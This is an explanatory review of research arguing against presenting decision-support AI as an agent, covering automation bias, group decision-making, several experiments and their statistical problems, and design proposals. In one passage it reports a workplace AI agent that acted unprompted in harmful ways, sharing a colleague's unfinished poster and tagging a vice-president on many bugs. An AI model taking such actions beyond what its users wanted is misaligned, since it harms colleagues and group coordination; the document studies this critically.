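# Cabitza, Campagner and Simone on moving away from "agential" AI

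## The argument against treating AI as an agent

Decision-support AI is software that helps a person decide a case but leaves the final decision to them. For example, a radiologist opens a chest scan, and a program trained on thousands of older scans labelled with diagnoses marks a shadow on the left lung and displays "malignant, 87%" beside it. The radiologist looks at the scan and the suggestion, then signs a report.

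Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021), in *The need to move away from agential-AI*, argued that this arrangement rests on a design mistake. Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner were then at the University of Milano-Bicocca in Italy, and Carla Simone was at the University of Siegen in Germany. They opposed agential AI, which is AI that its makers design and present as an agent with its own judgement on a case. The "malignant, 87%" is an example of both agential AI and oracular support, meaning decision support that delivers one ready answer.

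"Agential" differs from "agentic", a word that became common later. Agentic AI carries out tasks by itself. Bagci (2026), in *Beyond autonomy*, describes such systems as pursuing goals independently, breaking vague tasks into steps and adapting to feedback. The scan reader above is agential but not agentic, because it takes no action. A program that books meetings in the background is agentic, but it doesn't offer an opinion as the scan reader does.

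Much of the argument depends on four more terms. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Prejudice against the machine is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because a machine gave it. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability through routine reliance on a tool. For example, a radiologist who always starts from the program's mark may in time get worse at finding shadows without it. Appropriation is how users fit a technology into their work practices, sometimes in ways the designers never intended.

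### From the pair to the group

The argument begins with the way designers usually picture the user, as one human paired with one AI system. Cabitza and colleagues call this assumption dyadic. Their criticism is not limited to machines that imitate colleagues. In their view, a program meant to boost a person's thinking and a program meant to replace that person belong on the same scale, because both start from a single mind and a single machine. Later evidence supports the observation, at least for research. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers that reported experiments on "human-AI teams", and in 34 of them the team was one human and one AI.

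Within the human-AI pair, the machine's output takes the form of a judgement. If developers see the program as a sort of expert, the obvious way to improve it is to make it right more often, so they work on small gains in accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues would rather evaluate the whole task: whether the people involved decided well, how long it took them, what followed from the decision and whether they were satisfied with it.

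Showing users a judgement on the screen can also lead them to take a side. A radiologist may defer to it or dismiss it for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. In their own experiment, Cabitza and colleagues found signs of prejudice against the machine among clinicians who read heart tracings. A common remedy is explainable AI, which shows users something of how a program reached its output. Cabitza and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since explanations can reinforce the biases they are meant to correct. A plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

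The next premise comes from research on computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people use computers to work together. Researchers in this field hold that expert knowledge is a social practice and that much of it is tacit, meaning that people act on it without writing it down. Databases record only traces of this knowledge. For example, a radiology report might say "probably benign, repeat in six months" but leave out the conversation in which a colleague remembered that the scanner produces odd shadows. A program trained on such reports learns from the traces, and its designers then present it to one person without accounting for those conversations. Two workplace projects that Cabitza, Campagner and Simone examined had run into trouble partly for this reason.

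They conclude from these premises that designers should support the group. In their view, intelligence and agency belong to the people who deliberate together, and the computer supplies material for them to consider.

Automation bias in human-AI pairs is a good reason to look for another design, but only a comparison could establish that groups with a different kind of software would do better. Not every decision is visibly collective, either, since one person working alone at night reads plenty of scans. Cabitza and colleagues answer that even solitary work sits in a network of relationships that stretches across time and place. That is reasonable as sociology, but whether it helps the person reading alone depends on what the software can provide from colleagues who are not there.

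### Two borrowed slogans

Cabitza, Campagner and Simone credit two predecessors. Ben Shneiderman (2021), a computer scientist who helped develop the study of human-computer interaction, predicted that future technologies would be "supertools and active appliances, rather than teammates, partners, and collaborators". His reasons concern control and responsibility, since people answer for what happens and so must be able to anticipate what the machine will do. His slogan was "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, had proposed in his 2018 book *Superminds* to move from "putting humans in the loop to putting computers in the group".

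Cabitza and colleagues treat Malone's and Shneiderman's points as similar. Both do stress the importance of groups, but they disagree about agency. Malone writes of "human and machine agents" working on the same problem, and adds that the humans may sometimes neither know nor care which kind they are dealing with. This is close to the view the 2021 paper opposes. Malone therefore supports the move from pair to group, but the refusal to treat the computer as a member of that group comes from Shneiderman.

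### Ba and the Knowledge Artifact

Cabitza and colleagues replace the human-machine pair with a group and its instrument. They call the group Ba, a Japanese word for a place, a field or an occasion. The organisational theorist Ikujiro Nonaka used the word for a shared setting in which people create knowledge together. Cabitza and colleagues apply it to the people themselves, a working group that argues over cases and learns from them, because they found "team" and "community" too static.

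The instrument is a Knowledge Artifact, a computer tool that a group makes, maintains and uses to support its shared knowledge work. One of its two essential properties is that its users keep changing it. The people who labelled the original training data often belong to a different community from the people who now use the program, and a model that suits one hospital's cases may suit another's badly. The software might therefore select informative new cases for the local doctors to label, then update itself using those labels.

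The second property is underspecification. An underspecified output gives partial, redundant or even conflicting indications, which people must assemble for themselves. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone compare these indications to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, some missing and some in the wrong place. Engineers would ordinarily want to combine the pieces into one answer. The three argue that a finished answer ends the discussion, whereas pieces that do not quite fit give people something to discuss and may remind someone of a relevant past case.

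Cabitza, Campagner and Simone list eight functions for such a tool. Some help with reasoning about an individual case, for instance by retrieving similar past cases or letting users alter a detail to see what changes. Others serve the group more directly. One shows how much of the training data is missing, how many people annotated it, how expert they were, what procedure they used to settle on the labels and how far they agreed. Three more are small predictive models that run beside the main one and estimate how difficult the annotators would have found a new case, how confident they would have been and how much they would have disagreed. Another extracts arguments from written comments, lists those already made and works out which support or contradict each other.

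In an invented example, five radiologists annotated the training scans, recording a diagnosis, a difficulty rating and their own confidence for each. They tended to split three to two on small shadows near the heart. Five people make ten pairs, and only four of those pairs agree in a three-to-two split, so raw agreement is 40%. (Cabitza, Campagner and Simone suggest Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that also corrects for agreement by chance.) The developers needed one label per scan, so they stored the majority's, "malignant". The main model learned from that label, without any information about the split.

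Now a new scan of this type arrives. The main model returns "malignant, 87%", and the three side models return high difficulty, low confidence and low agreement. Cabitza and colleagues single out this pattern as a warning that the stored labels for such cases are dubious, so the main model could be wrong and mislead its users. The 87% is then weaker evidence of malignancy, because it reflects how closely the scan resembles others that a bare majority called malignant, and that majority may have been wrong.

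A radiologist who sees only the percentage can accept or overrule it. Seeing the pattern gives the radiologist a reason to consult a colleague, and specifically a chest specialist if the data record shows that all five annotators were generalists. If one doctor points to the shadow's irregular edge and the other replies that it has not grown in two years, the argument tracker lists both points, marks the conflict and enters the 87% as one more item. The best reply to the worry about the night reader is also that the side models act as a rough stand-in for absent colleagues. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone themselves speak of simulating the annotators' verdict.

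The design may still rely on machine judgement. "Your colleagues would disagree about this one" is a prediction from a model that can be wrong, and users could defer to it or dismiss it like any other. But the display now contains reasons to doubt the main answer. The paper only sketched the eight functions, and none of its studies tested a Knowledge Artifact.

### Teammate or tool

Other researchers want designers to do the opposite and build AI as a teammate. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI has no consciousness or intentions, but argue that it can still count as a team member because collaboration depends more on complementary contributions than on mutual understanding. In education, *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) proposes designing for the joint performance of human and AI, even if this means a slightly less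 "optimal" AI that gives users a stronger sense of their own contribution. In medicine, Bagci wants "AI teammates, not AI doctors" and says the difference "is not just a matter of words".

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that current machines are not agents because they lack forethought and intention, and that talk of collaboration blurs the line between persons and artefacts. This argument is about what should be called an agent, so a designer could accept it and still build the same product.

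The product is often the same under either view. Bagci's successes are programs that write up a consultation while the doctor talks to the patient, and one that gathers the files for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists discuss a cancer case) in minutes instead of hours. Neither needs to give an opinion on the case. The second leaves experts more time to talk, which is roughly what Cabitza and colleagues want from a tool. Bagci also shares their worry about experts who give up a correct judgement when the machine gives a different answer.

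The experimental literature has the same problem with labels. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of this research, reports that "team" is used for things as different as one person taking AI advice, a classroom and a clinical workflow. In the largest cluster that Hughes and Habli found, 18 of 54 studies, an AI assists and a human makes the final decision. They found it hard to explain how the AI in these studies was more than a tool. They estimate that 25 of the 54 studies (46%) would not qualify if a team required distinct abilities and an AI that people see as a teammate. Their sample stops in April 2025 and consists largely of games and image sorting, so it is better evidence about researchers' vocabulary than about current products.

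Some current products do differ in design. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It had its own account, a memory for each team and a friendly persona, and it could act without being asked. The interviewers, who had no part in building it, spoke to 17 users. The agent had some successes, such as finding a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. Most of its failures involved unwritten rules. It shared a link to a colleague's unfinished poster, tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs and offered to arrange meetings for people who were content to argue in the chat. One user noticed that colleagues had stopped answering calls for help, because the agent's reaction made it look as if someone was dealing with them.

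These failures fit the 2021 premise about tacit knowledge fairly well, and the last is the kind of damage to group discussion that Cabitza, Campagner and Simone would fear. But Qadri and colleagues find the choice between tool and teammate too simple, and they do not conclude that the agent should go back to being a tool. Calling such a system a tool ignores the initiative it takes, while calling it a teammate makes it less clear who is accountable. Their evidence consists of impressions from one company and has little bearing on diagnosis.

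In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) imagines different roles for an AI system that warns of faults in factory machinery. As a teammate, it joins the maintenance meeting, defends its warning and proposes repairs. As a powerful tool, it serves a plant operator who draws conclusions alone, with no discussion planned. Herrmann notes that this arrangement respects the operator's autonomy but may overwhelm them. As a sparring partner, the system offers its own solution for comparison only after the operator has worked one out.

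Herrmann's example separates two choices that Cabitza and colleagues make together in their 2021 paper: whether the machine offers its own judgement, and whether the design serves a person or a group. The teammate in the meeting is an agent within a group, while the powerful tool can leave its user as isolated as an oracle does. Calling AI a tool therefore achieves only half of what Cabitza and colleagues want. If "teammate" means software that prepares files, the dispute is only about wording, but if the software offers its own judgement in the meeting, the dispute is about design.

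### Groups have biases too

Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that moving a decision from a pair to a group may replace one set of errors with another. They name groupthink, in which members withhold their doubts to preserve agreement; social loafing, in which people make less effort because others are there; group polarization, in which discussion pushes everyone towards a more extreme view; and escalation of commitment, in which a group sticks to a failing course because of what it has already invested. They leave to further research whether these would affect groups that use AI in areas such as medicine, law and credit.

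The admission is important, though it comes only in the last paragraph, because the case against the pair was also about bias. AI may also make some group failings worse. Richter and Schwabe, who favour AI team members, cite an experiment in which people with a digital brainstorming assistant began to free-ride and contributed less. One person can also bring automation bias into a group. If the senior radiologist speaks first and agrees with the 87%, the juniors now have two authorities to contradict. An argument tracker that kept the unanswered objection on the screen might help them, but nobody had tested that when the paper appeared.

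## The two experiments and two workplace cases of 2021

Cabitza and colleagues based their case against the human-AI pair on two experiments of their own and two software projects at a large IT company. One experiment examined how individual doctors respond to AI advice, and the other compared ways for a team to use AI. The projects produced tools that professionals had trouble fitting into their work.

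### Heart tracings with two wrong answers

In an online questionnaire, Cabitza and colleagues showed clinicians three short patient descriptions, each with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The clinicians had to imagine that their hospital had recently bought a certified AI system with a diagnostic accuracy of 96–97%. A senior cardiologist with 26 years of experience reading ECGs had disagreed with the system about these three cases and wanted a second opinion. Participants saw both diagnoses and could confirm either or reject both.

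Both diagnoses were wrong. The researchers randomly credited one to the cardiologist and the other to the AI, and half the participants read the AI's diagnosis first. These choices strengthen the design because neither the medical content nor the order on the page could explain a consistent preference for one source.

Clinicians confirmed one of the two wrong diagnoses in 70% of the answers. Of these confirmations, 57% were of the cardiologist's diagnosis and 43% were of the AI's. The difference was just within the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .044), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4.4% of the time if the source made no difference. Participants also rated the AI's diagnoses as less plausible overall.

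Cardiologists rejected both diagnoses in 35% of their answers, compared with 18% for other doctors, and the more experienced ECG readers did so in 50%, compared with 25% for the less experienced. Less skilled readers rated the AI's diagnoses more reliable than highly skilled readers did, and women rated them more reliable than men did. Cabitza and colleagues concluded that clinicians in general show prejudice against the machine, but that some groups may rely on it too much and eventually lose skill.

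"Prejudice" is a strong word for the first finding, because the clinicians had reasons to side with the cardiologist, a very experienced colleague who knew the AI's conclusion and still disagreed. A doctor who defers to seniority might make the same choice between two humans. Only the AI came with an accuracy figure, and it was impressive, but average accuracy is a poor guide to who is right in the few cases where an expert objects, since those cases are probably harder than most. Replacing the AI with a junior doctor in one version of the questionnaire would have helped to separate distrust of machines from respect for rank.

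The 70% is also hard to interpret, because the experiment had no arm without an AI and the reported results include no unaided readings. Many of the clinicians might have made the same mistakes on their own, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers came from the advice. Cabitza and colleagues anticipated this problem and described a follow-up survey, four months later, in which the same people would read the same tracings without a suggested diagnosis, but they give no results from it.

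People also follow bad advice when they believe it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both radiologists and non-radiologists did much worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice.

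The radiologists in that experiment rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, yet they relied on it just as much, so behaviour can't be safely inferred from ratings. In the ECG experiment, both ratings and choices favoured the human, perhaps because the clinicians chose between two advisers who disagreed, whereas Gaube and colleagues presented one adviser at a time. Distrust of machines may matter mainly when a human offers an alternative.

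Attitudes may also have changed since then. The trade news site DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* that found the opposite tendency. An AI wrongly classified patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment for an invented disease, and doctors kept trusting the classification after seeing results that contradicted it.

The ECG figures contain some discrepancies. Cabitza and colleagues report 73 clinicians in their methods and 75 in their results. They report 246 interpretations, although 75 people reading three tracings each could supply at most 225. Their summary table lists all 75 participants as cardiologists, but their analysis compares cardiologists with other specialists. These may be clerical slips, but the main result is close enough to the threshold for statistical significance that small errors could matter. Seventy per cent of 246 is about 172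 confirmations, which would divide into roughly 98 for the human and 74 for the AI. A simple test of that division against an even split gives a p-value of about .07. The test also treats all the answers as independent, although each clinician gave several.

The evidence that perceptions of the AI's reliability differed by sex and skill is weaker still (p = .045 and .048). The researchers examined several participant characteristics, which raises the chance that one or two would reach statistical significance by chance alone. The higher rejection rate among experienced readers is more convincing (p = .005). Deskilling takes months or years, so a questionnaire with three tracings could not detect it.

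### The geography quiz

Participants in the ECG experiment worked separately, so the experiment could not show whether a group would do better. Cabitza and colleagues tested this with a geography quiz. About 200 students in a human-computer interaction class took a preliminary test of 18 questions, with 14 seconds for each. The researchers then used the scores to form six teams of three types.

The two Centaur teams each had three members, all from the top scorers. For each question, one member was responsible for the team's answer and could consult an AI that was supposedly 85% accurate. If there was a disagreement, that member could also ask a teammate for a second opinion under fixed rules. This was the "agential" condition, with little open discussion.

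The two Aurigae teams (Latin for "charioteers") had five members each, with average to low scores. They received advice from an AI that was 46% accurate and then discussed the options for a limited time. Here the researchers meant the AI to start a conversation. The two Legionary teams also had five members each, with slightly lower scores. They had no AI and could discuss every question freely.

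The main quiz had 24 questions with four options each. Every member answered alone before the team gave a joint answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for each type of team, with the changes in percentage points.

| Team type | AI accuracy | Preliminary score | Individual score | Group score | Group minus preliminary | Group minus individual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
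| Centaurs | 85% | 67.3% | 37% | 62.5% | −4.8 | +25.5 |
| Aurigae | 46% | 43.8% | 34.3% | 54% | +10.2 | +19.7 |
| Legionaries | none | 40.9% | 47.8% | 73% | +32.1 | +25.2 |

Cabitza and colleagues report that the Aurigae improved more than the Centaurs, and suggest that AI may be more useful as a trigger for discussion than as an oracle. But which group improved more depends on the baseline. The Aurigae gained 10.2 points over the preliminary test, while the Centaurs lost 4.8. Compared with the answers that members gave alone in the main quiz, the Centaurs gained more, at 25.5 points against 19.7 for the Aurigae. The Legionaries' advantage over the Centaurs also disappears on this second measure.

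The individual answers are a better baseline than the preliminary test scores because they concern the same 24 questions as the group answers. The preliminary test included questions of varying difficulty, whereas the main quiz left out the easy ones. Picking the top scorers from 200 people also selects some who were lucky that day, and their scores will tend to fall on the next test whatever happens in between. One Centaur scored 82% in the preliminary test but 25% alone in the main quiz, which is the average score from guessing among four options.

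The Centaurs' average had already dropped from 67.3% to 37% in the answers they gave on their own, before the team used any support. It recovered to 62.5% once they could consult the AI and a teammate. The drop is hard to attribute to the AI because it came before the AI's advice. Expecting help might have made the Centaurs less careful with their individual answers, but the experiment offers no way to check this.

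If the AI really was 85% accurate, a Centaur team could have scored about 85% by copying it every time. The Centaurs fell more than 20 points short of that, so they seem to have relied on the AI too little rather than too much. They may have distrusted it, or they may not have consulted it, since doing so was optional. Cabitza and colleagues don't report how often the teams consulted it. The shortfall is not unusual. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, researchers at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence found that combinations of humans and AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

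The Centaurs and Aurigae also differed in team size, ability, the accuracy of their AI and how freely they could talk, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the AI's role. Five people have more knowledge to pool than three, and a simple vote among them might have raised the score without any conversation. A fairer test would assign people at random to teams of equal size, give every team the same AI and vary only the AI's role in the discussion.

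The Aurigae and the Legionaries are more closely matched, with five members per team and similar preliminary scores. The teams without the AI scored 73%, and the teams that used it as a trigger scored 54%. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion matters more than any computer support. But the AI was a poor trigger because it was wrong more than half the time, and a better one might have helped the Aurigae. The time limit on their discussions may also have lowered their score.

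With two teams of each type, one unusual team can also decide the outcome. The two Legionary teams scored 88% and 58%, while both Aurigae teams scored 54%. Most of the Legionaries' lead came from one team, whose members were already ahead when they answered alone. Those members' individual scores average 53%, although the printed table gives 58%.

Among the group scores, only the difference between the Aurigae and the Legionaries was significant (p = .026), and even that figure is doubtful. It comes from a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. With six team scores in three pairs, the test statistic cannot exceed 5, but Cabitza and colleagues report 6.829. They must have analysed something other than the six team scores, perhaps individual answers, but they do not explain what. Answers from the same team are not independent,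 so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The number of participants is also inconsistent, given as 16 in the text and 26 in the tables.

Cabitza and colleagues compared each type of team's answers with its members' individual answers. The gain was significant for the Centaurs and the Legionaries but not for the Aurigae (p = .08), the design they favour. Their summary table also lists higher satisfaction for the protocols with more discussion, but they give no satisfaction scores.

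In all six quiz teams, the joint answers were more accurate than those of the team's best member. The Legionaries' improvement cannot have come from an AI, so pooling what people knew evidently helped. This is reasonable evidence that groups can outperform their members at geography, but the quiz provides very weak evidence about what role AI should play in a group.

### The sales tool

Unlike a quiz, the company projects involved people with established jobs and habits. Cabitza and colleagues drew on published studies and on discussions with a key member of the project teams, but did not run the projects themselves.

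In their account, the sales project began with a simple formula for spotting clients likely to leave. The developers then built a machine-learning model with a precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) above 90%. The sellers could not see how the data led to the predictions, did not find the model clearly useful and eventually stopped using it.

The original study ends differently. In *Acting on Analytics*, Blomberg, Megahed and Strong (2018) describe a two-year project they carried out as researchers at IBM. They built the tools for people who sold cloud computing. Clients pay for this service according to use, so they can cut their spending sharply without changing their contracts. The researchers looked for warning signs of such cuts in three years of revenue records.

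Their simple formula, Q = C3/(A6/2), divides the revenue from a client over the latest three months by the average three-month revenue from that client over the preceding six months. For example, a client that spent $600,000 over six months and then $150,000 over the next three has a quotient of 150,000/300,000, or 0.5. The formula produced a short list of clients at risk, about half of whom would leave within six months unless someone acted. Very few clients left overall, so a list on which half would leave was informative, though some sellers thought 50% sounded like a coin toss.

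The machine-learning model instead predicted which clients' revenue would grow or shrink by 50%, a percentage the researchers chose. It used several features of the data, some of them abstract, and its results could look strange. For example, a client might appear on the list for 30% growth but not on the list for 20%, because the model made each prediction separately. The researchers worried that such results would make sellers distrust the model, so they did not let sellers adjust the percentage.

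The 90% figure is for this second model. But the project ended after a change of leadership and a shift in resources, before the sellers had "a chance to fully engage" with the model's predictions. Blomberg and colleagues do not report that sellers abandoned it. Cabitza and colleagues may have learned more from their informant, but the published study does not support their version. If sellers had given up the model after months of good predictions, that would be evidence that accuracy is not enough for appropriation. Because the trial was interrupted, the question remains open, and Blomberg and colleagues hoped that sellers would need less explanation once they had experienced the model's accuracy.

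The study supports the claim that databases miss much of what people know. Sellers noticed that the software had merged unrelated customers with similar names. A sales executive pointed out that some contracts had fixed end dates, so a fall in revenue was no cause for alarm. The risk list also didn't show why a client might leave, such as a reorganisation, a service outage or use of a competitor, or what a seller could do about it. The researchers sent questions about causes and recovery plans with their reports, but few sellers answered because recording such things was not part of their work.

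It is less clear that the agential design was to blame. The simple formula and the complex model both gave sellers a ready list of clients, so both were oracular. Sellers found the formula easier to trust, despite its much lower precision, because they could check its results against the revenue figures. This supports making tools easier to understand, which Cabitza and colleagues consider an insufficient remedy. The project did not compare sellers who used the list alone with sellers who discussed it.

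### The architects' tool

The case of the IT architects bears more directly on group work. They design computer systems for clients, starting from long documents that describe the clients' needs. The company built a tool to classify the contents of these documents, extract the requirements and search for the best configuration.

According to Cabitza and colleagues, the architects were keen to make the tool work, but it missed unstated connections between requirements and handled repeated passages inconsistently. It also left out conditions that had no effect on the technical solution but still belonged in the reply to the client. It did not account for how the architects coordinated through frequent conference calls, in which they exchanged tips and adjusted their designs to one another's. The tool could record changes to requirements but not the reasons for them.

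The architects asked for changes that resemble parts of the Knowledge Artifact, the shared and adaptable tool that Cabitza and colleagues propose. They wanted to see how uncertain each classification was and why, and to be able to add information about the context. These requests are the best support for the proposal in the four studies, because they came from professionals who had tried a tool in their own field. But nobody reports how the architects would have done with a tool that met them.

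Wolf and Blomberg (2019), in *Intelligent Systems in Everyday Work Practices*, describe a field study of what appears to be the same tool. The architects in their study also asked how the tool would fit with the other processes in their design work. But Wolf and Blomberg treat intelligent systems as "actors within a sociotechnical system", which is hard to reconcile with the argument against seeing AI as an agent. So researchers can notice the same coordination problem without accepting the 2021 explanation of its cause.

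Both projects took place at one company, and Jeanette Blomberg studied both. Cabitza and colleagues examined them after they had ended. Such cases are good for finding problems that a laboratory would miss, such as a tool that ignores the conference calls in which people settle a design. They cannot show how common these problems are, because the sample contains no projects that succeeded. They are also weak evidence about causes. Cabitza and colleagues give the architects' struggle to fit the tool into their work as only one reason their project ended, and a sales tool built for group discussion would have faced the same change of leadership.

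## The 2022 proposal for open, multiple and adjunct decision support

The 2021 paper sketched a Knowledge Artifact but did not settle when during a decision people should consult it. Cabitza and Chiara Natali, who had no part in the 2021 paper, took up that question in *Open, multiple, adjunct. Decision support at the time of relational AI* (2022). They published a three-page conference paper and a longer version under the same title. Both versions make design arguments and report no new experiment. The title adapts that of Giorgio De Michelis's 1998 book *Aperto, molteplice, continuo* ("Open, multiple, continuous"), which is about the design and use of artefacts, especially digital ones.

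Both versions begin with a list of seven requirements for decision support and then describe eight. The opening list omits "reflective".

### Eight requirements and one wrist

In an invented example, a patient has fallen on an outstretched hand, and a doctor orders an x-ray of the wrist. A model gives "no fracture" a score of 58%, a fracture of the scaphoid (a small bone near the base of the thumb) 31%, a fracture of the radius 8% and everything else 3%. An oracular system displays only the top answer, "no fracture". The doctor had wondered about the scaphoid but now sends the patient home.

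A *multiple* system would display several indications, possibly from competing models. One model, tuned to miss as few fractures as possible, might return "scaphoid fracture", while another, tuned to avoid false alarms, might return "no fracture". Cabitza and Natali want users to see the conflict because the case is ambiguous.

A *cautious* system gives an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, which may depend on the risk of the task and the user's expertise. With a threshold of 80%, the system would give no answer for this wrist, because its confidence in its best answer is only 58%.

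A *vague* system lists several diagnoses and is meant to include the right one with high confidence. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which uses past results to decide how long the list should be. Suppose the developers run the model on 99 earlier x-rays with known diagnoses and rank the scores it gave the correct diagnoses from highest to lowest. The 90th score is 15%. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that scores at least 15%, which here means "no fracture" and "scaphoid fracture". If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so that diagnosis has a 90% chance of being listed. This figure is an average over many patients and does not guarantee the result for this wrist. It also stops holding if the hospital begins to see a different kind of patient.

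Caution and vagueness seem to conflict, since a cautious system abstains where a vague one gives a list. Cabitza and Natali suggest listing alternatives when there are several possible answers and abstaining when there are only two. This makes sense, because a list containing both "fracture" and "no fracture" would tell the doctor nothing.

Three more requirements concern how the doctor thinks about the case, and the first two correspond to functions of the Knowledge Artifact. With a *continuous* system whose model also uses the patient's symptoms, the doctor could delete "pain at the base of the thumb" and see the scaphoid score fall from 31% to 6%. This shows what the model responds to, but not whether the bone is broken. With an *analogical* system, the doctor could look up the five most similar past cases and find four sprains and a fracture that appeared only on a second x-ray ten days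 later. A *reflective* system adds questions for the doctor, such as how sure they are on a scale of 1 to 10 or what the second-best diagnosis would be.

Finally, an *open* system updates itself with new cases, as the 2021 paper had proposed. Users also report whether the advice was correct and useful. The purpose is to limit concept drift, the growing mismatch between a model and a world that has changed since its training.

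With all this on the screen, the doctor has a reason to splint the wrist and repeat the x-ray. But the doctor also has far more to read, and a patient with a simple sprain may wear a splint unnecessarily.

### Putting the AI at the edge

The remaining requirement, *adjunct*, concerns the work process around the software. Cabitza and Natali define a collaboration protocol as a set of rules for how competent practitioners use AI in a task. The rules can specify what data the AI receives, what output people see, and whether they see it before or after doing their own work.

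An adjunct protocol keeps the AI at the "edges of the process". The AI may handle ancillary tasks that the decision does not have to wait for. It may also give a second opinion after one person or a small team has made and recorded an official decision. In the wrist example, the doctor would record "sprain" before seeing the list of diagnoses, then keep or revise that decision.

This position is softer than the 2021 one. An adjunct system still offers a machine's judgement as a second opinion, so what it displays can be agential. Because a single doctor may record the first decision, the protocol can also keep the pairing of one human with one AI. Herrmann's "sparring partner" would qualify as an adjunct system, since it offers a solution only after the plant operator has found one. Cabitza and Natali still hope that the output will prompt group discussion, and they still reject the idea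 of the computer as a teammate, but their protocol does not require a group.

They contrast adjunction with the "human in the loop", one of three forms of human oversight in the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. In their view, the phrase usually implies that computers do almost everything while a human stands by in case something goes wrong. People whose main job is to watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation. Cabitza and Natali add that the approach treats human and AI as symmetrical agents.

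The contrast between human-in-the-loop oversight and adjunct AI is less clear than Cabitza, Campagner and Simone suggest. They describe a human in the loop as someone who may intervene in every decision and even adjust the algorithm, which is an active role, and their definition of adjunction allows AI "under continuous human oversight". The clearest difference is the order of work. Under the usual kind of oversight, a person checks the machine's answer, whereas under a second-opinion protocol the person answers first and uses the machine's output as a check.

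Cabitza, Campagner and Simone call their larger goal "AI-decentered humanity." They worry that human-centred AI will gradually erode autonomy, intuition and accountability when it removes every difficulty from a task. They would rather fit AI into established work as something people can do without. They also argue that changing users' minds is simpler than changing the AI or persuading its vendors to change their plans. That may be true of warnings about automation, but someone, often the vendor, still has to build the features they propose.

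Many of those features are programmed inefficiencies, which deliberately make work slower or harder so that people have to pay attention. Designs of this kind later became known as "frictional AI". Cabitza and Natali compare them to a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and to an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand and makes its owner chase it. They are meant to encourage constructive distrust, a readiness to question the output, look for better evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

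### Why transparency and trustworthiness are missing

The list omits two qualities that most guidelines for AI include. Cabitza and Natali leave out transparency because they regard an explanation as another output that can be right and useful or wrong and harmful. If the wrist model highlights a harmless line on the bone as its reason for "scaphoid fracture", the doctor has two errors to detect. Even good explanations can make people more dependent on the system while appearing to support their judgement, which Cabitza and Natali call the "white box paradox".

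They omit trustworthiness because trust is a relation that grows or shrinks as people use a system, hear about its reputation and compare it with past experience. A developer therefore cannot build trust into the system in advance.

The argument about trust is sound, but it doesn't rule out requirements that would help users decide how far to trust a system, such as publishing error rates. The argument about transparency is weaker than it seems, because similar cases and altered inputs are also outputs and can mislead in the same way. Many researchers would also call them explanations. Cabitza and Natali expect users to rate the system's explanations, and elsewhere in the longer version they say that AI should present justifications for its advice. So their objection seems to be to treating an explanation as sufficient proof.

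Newer evidence is more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI when it provided an explanation (p = .002). This comparison is across very different experiments, so other differences between them may account for the result.

### Kasparov's law

Cabitza and Natali ran no experiment, so their case depends partly on other people's results. They cite "Kasparov's law", named after the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov describes a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers, which two American amateurs won with three computers. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong machine and, more remarkably, a strong human with a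 machine and a worse process.

The story illustrates the importance of process well, but it offers little support for adjunction. The amateurs won by directing their computers to look very deeply into positions, which put the machines at the centre of the work. It is also only one result, from a period (2005 to 2008) when, according to *Modeling the Centaur*, human-machine teams outperformed the best machines. Chess programs have improved greatly since then.

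Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, looked for the same effect in medicine. They simulated teams using ten radiologists' answers on 427 knee scans. One radiologist gave the first reading, and an AI with 81.7% accuracy gave the second. If they disagreed, another radiologist's answer broke the tie. These teams averaged 87.7% accuracy. A stronger AI working alone reached 84.5%, which was higher than any of the ten radiologists scored.

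Much of the gain can be expected from majority voting alone. If three readers are each right 81% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.81³ + 3 × 0.81² × 0.19, or about 90.5%. The simulated teams were less accurate than this, presumably because some scans were difficult for everyone.

The teams also made a different mix of errors from the strong AI, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Out of 100 knees with a lesion, the AI would miss about 5 and the teams about 17. Out of 100 healthy knees, the AI would raise about 24 false alarms and the teams about 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a torn ligament than to investigate a healthy one. The teams also needed at least two readings for every scan.

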